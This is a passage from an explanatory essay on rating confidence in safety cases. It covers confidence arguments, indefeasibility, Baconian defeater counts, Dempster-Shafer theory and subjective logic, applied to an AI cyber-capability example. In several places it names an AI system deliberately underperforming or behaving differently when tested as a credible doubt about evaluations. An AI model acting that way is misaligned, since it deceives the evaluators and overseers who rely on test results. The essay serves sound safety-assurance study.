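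Written arguments help only if people criticise them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias, cases written after the fact and cases treated as paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice. A participant in the study by Diemert and colleagues said their organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it began to search for defeaters. The first search found about 25 problems that nobody had seen, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. The same participant liked quantitative methods, so a practitioner can value both those methods and the search for defeaters.

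Giving reasons for every assumption can make a case hard to read. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting the case into two connected arguments. The safety argument explains why the system is safe, and the confidence argument explains why a reader should trust the safety argument's structure and the material it rests on. They thought that mixing the two had encouraged developers to include unnecessary arguments and evidence.

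The developer works through the safety argument and marks each place where a reader could ask, "Why should I believe that?" These marks are called assurance claim points, and each leads to a confidence argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) gives the example of a safety argument that deals with every hazard, which needs a confidence argument for why the developer believes the list of hazards is complete.

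In the cyber example, one mark would go on the link between the test scores and the claim about real attackers. Its confidence argument might describe how testers chose the tasks, what tools they gave the system, and whether outside experts tried to do better. Another mark would go on the scores, with an argument that the scoring software works. A reader who wants only the outline can skip both arguments, and a critic can go straight to the link that looks weakest.

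The structure shows a reviewer where to look, but it does not determine how strong a confidence argument must be. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reports that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess arguments whose premises support their conclusion without proving it. A confidence argument also contains assumptions, and a critic can ask for reasons to accept them.

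### The regress of assumptions

If every premise needs a probability, and every probability depends on a further premise, a developer can never finish assigning them. Suppose a developer is 99.5% sure that test results will carry over to deployment, provided that experience with earlier systems is a fair guide. That proviso is another assumption, so it needs a probability. The developer might be 98% sure of it, but only on the assumption that the records of those earlier systems are complete, and that assumption needs a probability too.

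Bayesians can reply that the developer should stop when further work could no longer change the decision. Let q be the credence in the main assumption if the background premises are true, and let d be the greatest doubt the developer has about those premises. If they are false, the main assumption might still be true or might certainly be false. The developer's overall credence therefore lies between

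q × (1 − d) and q × (1 − d) + d.

With q = 0.995 and d = 0.02, the credence is between 97.5% and 99.5%. If the release is worthwhile at any credence above 90%, the developer can stop, because how that last 2% is divided won't change the decision. If the release requires 99%, they have to continue.

The reply works well when the required credence is far from the estimate. It works less well when a mistake would be very harmful, because the required credence is then close to 100% and even a small doubt about the background matters. The reply also depends on the 2% figure, which has its own premises. At some point the developer has to accept a judgement such as "no more than 2%" without calculating a probability for everything behind it.

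So the regress is a good objection to quantifying every premise, but a weak reason to avoid numbers altogether, because giving reasons leads to the same regress. A critic can ask for a reason for each reason, so a reviewer who uses no numbers also has to stop somewhere.

Another version of the regress concerns how probable it is that a stated probability is correct. This version is easier to answer. A developer who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 90% or 98% can use the average, 94%, in a single decision. The spread between the two figures may be a reason to investigate further before deciding, but the developer does not need to add another level of probabilities.

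### Accepting a claim without being certain of it

If every chain of reasons ends in something people accept without proof, it matters what acceptance commits them to. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), distinguished acceptance from belief. In Cohen's sense, people believe a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true when they consider it, and they accept it if they adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent, and build a case on that premise, while feeling unsure.

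A reviewer can do the same with the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. A reviewer who accepts it is deciding to reason as if the tests are a fair guide for this release, with these users and this monitoring. The reviewer is not claiming to be certain, and can decide differently about a wider release. Other people can fairly ask the reviewer to defend this policy because the reviewer chose it, whereas it would make less sense to ask someone to defend a feeling.

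This partly answers the Bayesian complaint that an accepted assumption counts as certain. It does count as certain within the argument, but the reviewer can record the remaining doubt outside the argument and plan for it. If the reviewer doesn't record it, the complaint is correct.

Cohen's distinction shows that it can make sense to accept something without being certain of it, but it does not provide a standard for when a reviewer should. The lawyer accepts a premise because the job requires it, whatever the evidence, and safety engineers need a stricter standard than that.

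### Indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby take their standard, indefeasibility, from the theory of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if people have considered and answered credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. Known doubts may remain if the developer is confident that they would not change it. Developers and reviewers can stop when a case meets this standard.

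This is close to the Bayesian rule for ending the regress, since in both cases people stop when more inquiry would not change the decision. But a Bayesian shows this by calculation, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a judgement that people can defend against criticism.

To apply the standard to the cyber example, the developer and reviewers would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer rewrites each step so that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Here this means stating as a sideclaim that the tasks represent real attacks and brought out the system's full ability.
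2. The developer writes a justification for each step and each piece of evidence. Reviewers also ask how much the evidence should change their minds. Tests that a dangerous system would have failed just as often add little.
3. Developers and reviewers look for defeaters, such as the possibility that the system deliberately underperformed. While a defeater stands, the claim it affects counts as unsupported. It does not count as false, because a bad test does not show that the system is dangerous.
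4. The developer resolves each defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt.
5. The evaluators write what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement. It gives their decision on deployment, their understanding of the system, the doubts they explored and the evidence that would have proved them wrong.

The first step shifts the doubt from whether the conclusion follows from the test results to whether the new sideclaim is true. The doubt may be just as large after the rewrite, but critics now know exactly which claim to attack.

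It is harder for reviewers to be confident that they have not overlooked an important doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby say this takes near-complete understanding of how the system works and of its hazards. They set out the method mainly for conventional systems, such as aircraft flight controls, and treat AI separately. Developers of frontier AI do not understand their systems nearly that well. If reviewers applied the standard strictly, many AI safety cases would probably fail at the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, because sandbagging and behaviour that changes during tests are credible doubts and hard to rule out.

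Bloomfield and Rushby put logical judgement first, but they accept some uses of numbers. If the required property is a failure rate, they recommend stating the rate in the claim and arguing for it. They also allow an optional calculation of confidence, because a logical check gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot show how much confidence a developer loses by doing cheaper tests. Anyone who does the calculation should justify the probability they give each assumption, for example from historical experience. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the resulting figure by itself, and use it to compare arguments or parts of one argument. Rushby, writing alone in 2015, said his view of probabilistic methods was more optimistic than the one in an earlier NASA report to which he had contributed.

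Numbers can also be used in the second step, which is judging how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby let experts give their judgments in words, which are then converted into representative probabilities. "Neutral" becomes 0.5, "confident" 0.9 and "very confident" 0.99. If evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident, one measure of its weight is the logarithm of 0.9 / 0.5, which is about 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this result lukewarm and would ask the expert further questions.

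### Four classes of residual doubt

Reviewers who accept a residual doubt have to show that its risk is small. Bloomfield and Rushby define this risk as the likelihood that the developer was wrong to accept the doubt, combined with the worst possible consequences of that mistake. They compare this risk with a threshold for concern and sort doubts into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | What the developer does |
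|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone poses a risk above the threshold | Removes the doubt or reduces the risk |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keeps track of the total |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose total risk is below the threshold | May accept the group |
| Negligible | Similar doubts that are trivial even when there are many of them | May accept them |

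Bloomfield and Rushby take their example of a minor doubt from static analysis, in which a program checks software without running it. The program sometimes cannot determine whether a piece of code is safe, so a person has to decide and might make a mistake. They suggest that 10 such decisions might be fine but 100 would not. Warnings about programming style might be negligible however many there are. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment.

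A doubt about the evaluation-to-deployment assumption differs from both examples. The cyber case has only one such assumption, and if it is false, the system might help someone attack critical infrastructure. Because the consequences are that bad, the doubt can fall below the threshold only if it is very unlikely to be justified.

### Whether the number is absent or only unstated

Let p be the probability that a residual doubt is justified, c the cost if it is, and T the highest expected cost that reviewers will tolerate. A doubt is below the threshold if

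p × c < T, or equivalently p < T / c.

If the harm would be 1,000 times the tolerable expected cost, a reviewer who calls the doubt negligible is committed to a probability below 0.1%. Anyone who knows the size of the harm and the tolerable expected cost can work out that figure, even if the reviewer never wrote it down.

Someone who prefers to avoid numbers could reply that people often compare things without measuring them, as when they judge that a cup holds less water than a bath. In the same way, a reviewer could judge that a doubt about an AI system poses less risk than another doubt that regulators already tolerate. This is a reasonable defence for a single doubt, because the reviewer can compare the two risks without a figure for either.

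The defence fails once doubts accumulate. A reviewer who knows only that each doubt is below the threshold cannot tell how many together would exceed it. To know that ten minor doubts are acceptable and 100 are not, the reviewer needs a rough idea of how large each one is compared with the threshold.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, derive their treatment of residual doubts from a probability formula. They show that the probability that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities of three kinds of doubt: that a step has left out a possibility, that the evidence is faulty, and that the justification for a step is inadequate. They ask only for estimates good enough for reviewers to tell whether a doubt is significant, which experts can for now provide through a documented review.

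So this method usually relies on an unstated upper limit on the probability that a doubt is justified. A reviewer could write that limit down without adopting a full Bayesian calculation. "We accept this doubt because we think the chance that it is justified is below 0.1%" is more informative than "we consider this doubt negligible", and easier to challenge. For the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, the obvious challenge is to ask what evidence could justify a figure that low.

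## The Baconian view, which counts the doubts that have been answered

Baconians measure confidence in a claim by how many of the known doubts about it have been answered, and report the result as "x out of y". On this view, a claim gains support when attempts to refute it fail, and favourable results count only if they remove a reason for doubt.

### From Bacon's tables to Cohen's tests

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed a procedure for finding the causes of natural phenomena such as heat. The investigator makes one table of cases where heat is present, such as sunlight and lightning, another of similar cases where it is absent, and a third of cases where it varies in degree. The investigator then looks for something that is present whenever heat is present, is absent whenever heat is absent, and rises and falls with it. One counterexample is enough to reject a proposed cause.

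Philosophers call this eliminative induction. In a NASA report, *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) explains that Bacon thought little of conclusions drawn from a list of favourable cases. Bacon thought a rule gained support as it held in more of the relevant circumstances. He planned to define the method more precisely in a later volume but never did.

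L. Jonathan Cohen formally defined eliminative induction in the 1970s. One of his examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and checked whether bees came back to it. The bees might have been following a smell or a shape, so he varied those too.

In Cohen's system, researchers list the circumstances that have overturned similar hypotheses, most important first. The first test varies the first circumstance, the second test varies the first two, and so on. If there are five tests and a hypothesis passes the third but not the fourth, its support is 3 out of 5. Repeating a test cannot raise that support. More trials with the same smell and shape might make von Frisch more confident in his result under those conditions, but they could not show that it holds under others.

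### How Cohen's support differs from probability

In ordinary probability, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%, so anyone who is 30% sure of a claim has to be 70% sure that it is false. Cohen's inductive support has no such rule. Levi (2008) explains in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* that if a claim has some support then its negation has none, but both can have none. Before anyone has investigated whether a set of attack tasks is representative, the claim that it is and the claim that it is not both have support of 0, because nobody has yet shown anything either way.

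*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) uses a legal example to argue that courts need this kind of measure. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed the fence. The probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%. If a civil court needs only a balance of probability, the organisers should win their case against the spectator. They should also win against each of the other 999, and so collect 1,000 admission fees although 499 people had already paid.

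Cohen thought this plainly unjust. In his system the organisers lose, because they have no evidence about the spectator to support their claim. The example is a good reason to think a verdict needs more than a probability just above 50%. But it does not show that 50.1% is the wrong probability, and someone who had to bet on whether the spectator paid would do well to use it.

Under Cohen's rule for combining claims, the support for two claims together equals the support for the weaker one. So if 20 assumptions each have support above some threshold, the claim that they are all true does too. This avoids the preface paradox, since someone who accepts each assumption can consistently accept them all. But small doubts never add up under this rule, so it hides the large combined doubt that a Bayesian would find in 20 slightly doubtful assumptions.

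### The weight of evidence

The rodeo figure of 50.1% also rests on no evidence about the particular spectator. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight, as distinct from whether the evidence supports or opposes a claim. *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, by Grigorova and Maibaum, quotes a definition of weight as a balance between "relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance".

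Suppose two reviewers estimate the chance that the next test result will carry over to deployment. The first has no records and thinks every success rate equally likely. The second started with the same view but has seen 1,000 earlier results, of which 500 carried over. Both should answer 50%. If they then learn that one more result carried over, the first should move to about 67%, but the second only to about 50.05%.

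Baconians correctly object that a single probability does not distinguish these reviewers, but a Bayesian model does, because it includes how much new evidence would change each reviewer's credence. The difference would not affect an immediate decision, but the reviewer without records has much more to gain from investigating before deciding.

Grigorova and Maibaum recommend reporting weight as one of several measures of confidence, and think Baconian methods suit it best. In these methods, the count of answered and unanswered doubts shows how complete the evidence is. They would still use Bayesian methods where there is enough information for them. Dempster-Shafer theory has another measure of thin evidence, uncommitted belief. However, a Baconian count measures completeness only against the doubts people have thought of, so it can be high even when they have overlooked most of what matters.

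### Counting defeaters

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a report for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, turned these ideas into a method for assurance cases. An analyst lists the defeaters of the claim, of the evidence and of the inference between them, then looks for evidence or an argument that shows each defeater to be false. The analyst reports the number of defeaters eliminated out of the total.

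Their example is a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so bad that the block fails every time it runs. The evidence is a single test, which ran three of the blocks successfully. Eight defeaters apply:

- Four concern the claim, since any of the four blocks might contain such an error. The test eliminates three of these.
- Three concern the evidence. The test oracle might be wrong, the results might come from a different version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran might be inaccurate. Nobody has eliminated any of these.
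- One concerns the inference, since there might be conditions in which a block runs successfully but still contains such an error. The definition of the error rules this out.

The result is 4 out of 8 doubts answered. Goodenough and colleagues warn against reducing this to 1 out of 2, which would mean that only one doubt remained, or reading it as 50%. To combine two claims, the analyst pools the doubts about each, removes duplicates, and adds any doubts about the step joining the claims. If 3 out of 4 doubts about one claim and 2 out of 5 about another have been answered, and there are no duplicates, the pooled count is 5 out of 9 before any doubts about the joining step are added. Under Cohen's rule, by contrast, the combined claim would get the lower of the two grades.

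Goodenough and colleagues say that confidence in this sense has little or nothing to do with the probability that a claim is true. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error. The probability that the program has none is about 99.6% before the test and 99.9% after it, so the test seems to achieve very little. But the count of answered doubts about the four blocks rises from 0 out of 4 to 3 out of 4. They think this gives a better idea of why the test should increase confidence.

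The count better shows what the test achieved. But if the figure of 1 in 1,000 is well founded, the program was already very likely to be free of these errors, and a manager who saw only "0 out of 4" would think it much riskier than it was. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people will want to know how likely a system is to be safe, so they put the probability in the claim, for example "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and count the doubts about that claim.

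If an analyst cannot eliminate a defeater, the recommended response is to change the system or narrow the claim. For example, if a device sometimes fails in the cold, the analyst can claim only that it is reliable above freezing. Narrowing the claim also works for some doubts about the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. If an AI system was tested without a web browser, the developer can limit the claim to deployments without one. But if the doubt is that the system behaves differently when tested, the narrower claim would cover only its behaviour in tests, which would not help the developer decide whether to deploy it.

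### A misleading score for the link from tests to deployment

Suppose two developers each test an AI system on cyber-attack tasks, and both systems fail. Each developer needs to assume that this inability carries over to real use. Reviewers give both developers the same list of ten defeaters. Developer A answers nine, but not the concern that its system may behave differently when tested. Developer B has a simpler system and good evidence that the system cannot tell tests from real use, but leaves five minor defeaters unanswered.

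| Defeater | What it attacks | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system may behave differently when tested | Inference | Open | Answered |
| Attackers may have better tools than the testers | Inference | Answered | Answered |
| The tasks may leave out an important kind of attack | Inference | Answered | Answered |
| The scoring software may have recorded successes as failures | Evidence | Answered | Answered |
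| Someone may already have used the system in a serious attack | Claim | Answered | Answered |
| One of the 500 logs has the wrong date | Evidence | Answered | Open |
| Two of the 500 runs stopped early | Evidence | Answered | Open |
| One task appears twice in the set | Evidence | Answered | Open |
| One task has a spelling mistake in its instructions | Evidence | Answered | Open |
| The practice network was slightly slower than most real ones | Inference | Answered | Open |
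| **Baconian probability** | | **9 out of 10** | **5 out of 10** |

Developer A has the higher score but the weaker case, because all the test results could be misleading if its one open doubt is justified. Developer B's five open doubts would hardly change the conclusion even if they were all justified.

Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that Developer A's open doubt would overturn the conclusion, and a 0.01% chance for each of Developer B's. The total for Developer B is at most 0.05%, or 1/200 of Developer A's. The scores make Developer B look worse, although they correctly measure how much of the list each developer has dealt with. The list is much more useful than the score because anyone who reads it can see the problem at once.

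### Graydon's criticism of the count

Graydon argues that Goodenough and colleagues changed the meaning of Baconian probability. Cohen's grades are ranks, like finishing positions in a race. They show which of two similar hypotheses has more support, but not how much more, so adding them makes no sense. Goodenough and colleagues treat the grades as quantities and add them.

Cohen had rejected counting the tests that a hypothesis passes, partly because some tests matter more than others. For a hypothesis about birds' plumage, for example, whether the birds are mating is probably more relevant than the temperature. His ranks allow for this because the most important tests come first and each test includes all the earlier ones. The 2012 method dropped both conditions.

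Restoring the order would correct the scores in the table. If the five serious doubts come first, Developer B has answered all five and gets a rank of 5. Developer A's rank is the number of doubts listed before its open one, which is at most 4, and 0 if the open doubt comes first. But reviewers would have to agree on the order, and they could compare only arguments to which the same list applied.

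The change probably came from the work of David Schum, who studied evidence in legal cases. Schum applied Cohen's ideas to chains of reasoning, such as the steps from a witness's testimony to what the witness believes, to what they saw, and then to what happened. He added up the unanswered questions at each step to show how doubt accumulates. Graydon thinks Schum meant the totals as an illustration, because Schum repeatedly said that Baconian probabilities are ranks and that arithmetic on them is meaningless. Goodenough and colleagues relied on Schum's account of Cohen.

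Graydon describes two doubts about a software test report to show that defeaters are unequal. One is that the testers tested the wrong version of the software. The other is that a random memory error in the computer used to write the report changed the results without anyone noticing. Each doubt adds one to the total, even though the memory error is so unlikely that mentioning it seems absurd.

The total also depends on how finely people divide their doubts. In the four-block program example, Goodenough and colleagues found that if the analyst lists possible routes through the program instead of blocks, the same test gives 1 out of 2 instead of 3 out of 4. They concluded that scores from different arguments cannot be compared directly. With the same evidence, Developer A could raise its score to 18 out of 19 by dividing its answered doubt about attackers' tools into ten doubts about particular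 tools, and a critic could lower the original score to 9 out of 12 by dividing the open doubt into three.

The score can also penalise a thorough search. A team that stops after three easy doubts can report 3 out of 3, while a team that finds 40 and answers 36 reports 36 out of 40. This problem may grow as searches become easier. *CoDefeater* (2024) investigates whether language models can help people find new defeaters. If such a tool found another 30 doubts for Developer A, the developer's score would drop to 9 out of 40 before anyone had checked whether the new doubts were credible.

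A Baconian can fairly reply that confidence ought to fall when somebody discovers a new reason for doubt. But a serious doubt should lower it much more than a trivial one, and counting doubts gives both the same weight.

### Whether answering a doubt adds confidence

Specialists also disagree about what a developer gains by answering a doubt. Diemert and colleagues describe two views. One is that the answer only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the doubt. The other, which Goodenough and colleagues hold, is that finding and answering the doubt earns the developer extra confidence.

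Each position fits some cases. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that test results will carry over, and the other 10% already allows for problems such as faulty scoring. Showing that the scoring works removes part of that 10%, so the reviewer should end up more than 90% sure. If the reviewer had never thought about scoring, the 90% was too high. Raising the doubt should lower it, and answering the doubt may only bring it back to 90%.

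If every answered doubt earns credit, developers have a reason to invent easy ones. Some of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed said that authors can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which might artificially increase confidence in the case. For instance, an author can reword "the logs are complete" as "the logs may be incomplete", and the evidence that supported the claim then counts as eliminating a doubt.

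### Replies and revisions

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that defeaters are not equally likely, and said the score should ideally take likelihood or importance into account. By 2013, as Graydon reports, they had decided this was not essential. They argued that developers would not pad a case with trivial defeaters, just as they would not pad it with extremely unlikely hazards. In 2015 they advised looking at the number of doubts still open instead of the proportion answered.

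Neither reply solves the problem. Two honest analysts can divide the same doubts differently, as the example of blocks and routes shows. Counting only open doubts makes it pointless to pad a case with easy ones, but it still favours Developer A, which has one open doubt to Developer B's five. Graydon allowed that the count might be useful if most defeaters were similarly important, but he found no study that had tested this. He recommended renaming the measure and warning readers that nobody had established its validity.

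*Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, by Duan, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, converts the count into a probability curve whose shape depends on how many doubts have been answered and how many are still open. Scores of 4 out of 5 and 8 out of 10 both give a curve with an average of 0.8, but the curve for 8 out of 10 is narrower because it reflects more doubts. This difference in width captures something like Keynes's weight. However, the calculation still treats all doubts as equal, so Developer A gets an average of 0.9 and Developer B gets 0.5. These figures may be more misleading than the original scores because they look like ordinary probabilities.

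More recent work keeps the list of defeaters and adds information about each one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why somebody raised a defeater, what assumptions lie behind it, how severe its effects could be and the reason for any dismissal. For frontier AI, Barrett and colleagues propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, so that developers deal with the most significant ones as early as possible. They also keep the Assurance 2.0 rule that developers must refute or knowingly accept every defeater, so Developer A's case is unfinished despite its score of 9 out of 10.

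*Certus* (2025), a language for writing rules about confidence in assurance cases, lets people express degrees of confidence in a defeater, or doubt. An assessor can have low confidence in a doubt that is not very credible but nobody can rule out. This would let the assessor treat a spelling mistake differently from a system that changes its behaviour when tested. But someone then has to judge how credible each doubt is, which is close to the judgement that Bayesians wanted.

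## The Dempster-Shafer view, which leaves some belief uncommitted

In Dempster-Shafer theory, a reviewer can state how strongly the evidence supports an assumption, how strongly the evidence counts against it, and how much belief remains uncommitted. A reviewer with no evidence can therefore leave all their belief uncommitted instead of reporting 50%. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book.

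### Mass, belief and plausibility

One claim in an assurance case might be that a set of attack tasks is representative of real attacks. Someone using ordinary probability divides a total of 1 between "representative" and "not representative". In Dempster-Shafer theory, they can also give a share to the pair, meaning that the tasks are one or the other but the evidence doesn't show which. These shares, called masses, can't be negative and must add up to 1. The full list of them is called a mass function.

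Suppose an auditor reports that the tasks are representative. A reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the auditor checked properly, in which case the report is correct. If the auditor did not check properly, the report is worthless, but the tasks might still be representative. The reviewer therefore puts a mass of 0.6 on "representative" and 0.4 on the pair "representative or not representative". "Not representative" alone gets 0, because the reviewer has no evidence for it.

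Belief in a claim is the total mass that guarantees the claim, which here is 0.6. Plausibility is the total mass compatible with the claim, which is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. It also equals 1 minus the belief that the claim is false. The gap between the two, 0.4, is uncommitted belief. If the pair has no mass, belief and plausibility are equal and the reviewer has an ordinary probability.

With more outcomes, a reviewer can give mass to more combinations of them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a noisy sensor pointed at a traffic light. Some of its readings might support "red or yellow" without favouring either colour.

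The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. In the auditor example, 0.6 is the chance that the auditor's report settles the question, and the tasks could be representative even if it doesn't.

### Dempster's rule of combination

Now suppose another auditor independently reports that the tasks are not representative. The reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that this auditor checked properly. To combine the reports, the reviewer multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other.

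| | New report: not representative (0.5) | New report: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier report: representative (0.6)** | Contradiction: 0.30 | Representative: 0.30 |
| **Earlier report: uncommitted (0.4)** | Not representative: 0.20 | Uncommitted: 0.20 |

Since the auditors disagree, they cannot both have checked properly. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.30 and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.70, so that they add up to 1 again. The result is about 0.43 for "representative", 0.29 for "not representative" and 0.29 uncommitted. The new report reduces belief that the tasks are representative from 0.60 to 0.43, and its plausibility from 1 to 0.71.

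If the new auditor had agreed with the earlier one, nothing would have been discarded. The uncommitted mass would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and belief would rise to 0.8.

### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic builds on these ideas. An opinion about a claim has four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. The first three add up to 1, and uncertainty is the uncommitted part. The base rate is the probability someone would give the claim before seeing any evidence. For the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, this might be the share of earlier systems whose test results carried over.

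To turn an opinion into a single figure, called the projected probability, the reviewer divides the uncommitted belief according to the base rate:

projected probability = b + a × u.

Suppose Reviewer A's opinion of the assumption is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), listing belief, disbelief and uncertainty in that order, and Reviewer B's is (0.74, 0.24, 0.02). With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions project to 0.75:

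0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 and 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.75.

Reviewer A has much less evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual formula for making an opinion from r observations in favour of a claim and s against it:

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W, usually 2, controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. With W at 2, Reviewer A's opinion is equivalent to fewer than five observations and Reviewer B's to 98, so a change in the base rate affects Reviewer A's opinion more.

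| | Equivalent observations | Base rate 0.1 | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 4 for, 0.67 against | 63% | 75% | 87% |
| Reviewer B: (0.74, 0.24, 0.02) | 74 for, 24 against | 74.2% | 75% | 75.8% |

The base rate serves the same purpose as a Bayesian prior, and someone still has to choose it. But anyone can see from Reviewer A's opinion how much that choice matters. In the extreme case, a reviewer with no evidence has the opinion (0, 0, 1), and the projected probability equals the base rate.

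A Bayesian can represent the same information, so on this point the two sides differ mainly in how they record it. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, the kind of curve that Duan and colleagues used for Baconian counts. Both reviewers' curves have an average of 0.75, but Reviewer A's is much wider. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, accept that probability theory can represent this kind of uncertainty. They prefer subjective logic for practical reasons, since readers can see the uncertainty in each claim and analysts can combine opinions by standard rules.

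### How engineers apply the theory to assurance cases

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use a simplified version. They define confidence in a claim as the belief in it, treat the rest as uncertainty, and fix disbelief at zero. If tests and a formal verification independently support a claim, with confidence of 0.5 and 0.75, and each would fully establish the claim if sound, confidence in the claim is

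0.5 + 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

They justify the zero by assuming that the material at the bottom of a safety case cannot be false. This fits the evaluation-to-deployment assumption poorly, because that assumption can be false. The zero would make an assumption that outside testers had partly refuted look the same as one that nobody had investigated.

Herd and colleagues keep disbelief and apply subjective logic to a whole argument. They assign an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence. They assign two more to every link, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. They then use an operation called conditional deduction to calculate the opinion about the conclusion from these opinions.

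They offer two ways to treat an assumption. The developer can leave the claim conditional, so that it and every claim above it hold only if the assumption does. The developer can instead use deduction to include doubt about the assumption in the claim. The assumption is then marked as used, so that nobody subtracts the same doubt again higher up.

Their worked example is a small made-up argument with three pieces of evidence and an assumption, A1, attached to the top claim. They set the uncertainty in each link at 0.05 when its premise is true and tried three sets of opinions about the evidence.

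| Opinions about the evidence | Belief in top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete belief | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mixed, with belief from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Even perfect evidence leaves 0.14 of the belief uncommitted, because each link adds some uncertainty. But taking A1 into account doesn't change the figures, which is what deduction gives when people are certain of the assumption. The main results therefore don't include any doubt about A1.

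Herd and colleagues then vary the opinion of A1 while keeping the mixed evidence. They use what they call full belief (1, 0, 0), partial belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and full uncertainty (0, 1, 0). They find that less confidence in A1 makes confidence in the top claim lower and less precise.

The label "full uncertainty" is wrong for the opinion (0, 1, 0), which is total disbelief, as the paper's own description of it says. Full uncertainty would be (0, 0, 1). The paper uses the phrase correctly elsewhere, for the evidence. To see how much the mistake could matter, suppose the top claim is certainly false if A1 is false, and every base rate is 0.5. If A1 is true, the mixed evidence gives the top claim a projected probability of 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 84.5%. Multiplying this by the projected probability of A1 gives the top claim's overall projected probability.

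| Opinion of A1 | Meaning | Projected probability of A1 | Projected probability of the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Full belief | 100% | 84.5% |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Partial belief | 65% | 55% |
| (0, 0, 1) | Full uncertainty | 50% | 42% |
| (0, 1, 0) | Total disbelief | 0% | 0% |

A developer who has no idea whether test results carry over is in a different position from one who is sure they don't. The main attraction of Dempster-Shafer theory is that it distinguishes these positions, so anyone using the 2026 example should correct the label.

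Herd and colleagues also confuse the two positions in their example by assuming that a claim is certainly false if the evidence for it is bad. A disbelief of 0.3 in one piece of evidence therefore becomes a disbelief of 0.3 in the claim it supports. They describe this as conservative, and it does lower confidence, but Assurance 2.0 treats a claim that has lost its support as unsupported, not false. The opinion (0, 0, 1), which the method allows, would express this better.

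### Uncertainty that the formula misses

Herd and Heinemann's example is a real machine-learning component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formula turns these counts into the opinion (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008), where the last number, the uncommitted belief, is close to zero. They then add more uncertainty by hand, because they may not know enough about the quality of the test data.

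That adjustment is the most important step for the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. The formula takes account of the number of observations but not their relevance. An AI developer who ran 2,440 attack tasks would get the same uncertainty of 0.0008 even if none of the tasks resembled a real attack. Someone has to judge how much uncertainty to add for any doubt about relevance.

Herd and Heinemann also update the opinion while the detector is running. A monitor examines ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Belief rises gradually over frames without violations but drops at once after a violation. This deliberately departs from Bayesian updating so that a violation prompts quick action. In their simulations, belief fell after violations and then recovered slowly.

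An AI developer could use a similar method to revise its opinion of the evaluation-to-deployment assumption after release. But the cone monitor ran in a simulator, where it could compare the detector's output with the true position of every cone. A developer monitoring real users often has no record of the right answers.

### Zadeh's two doctors

In a 1984 book review, Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule with an example of two doctors who disagree. In one version, the first doctor puts a mass of 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on a brain tumour, and the second puts 0.9 on concussion and 0.1 on a brain tumour. The patient has exactly one of the three conditions.

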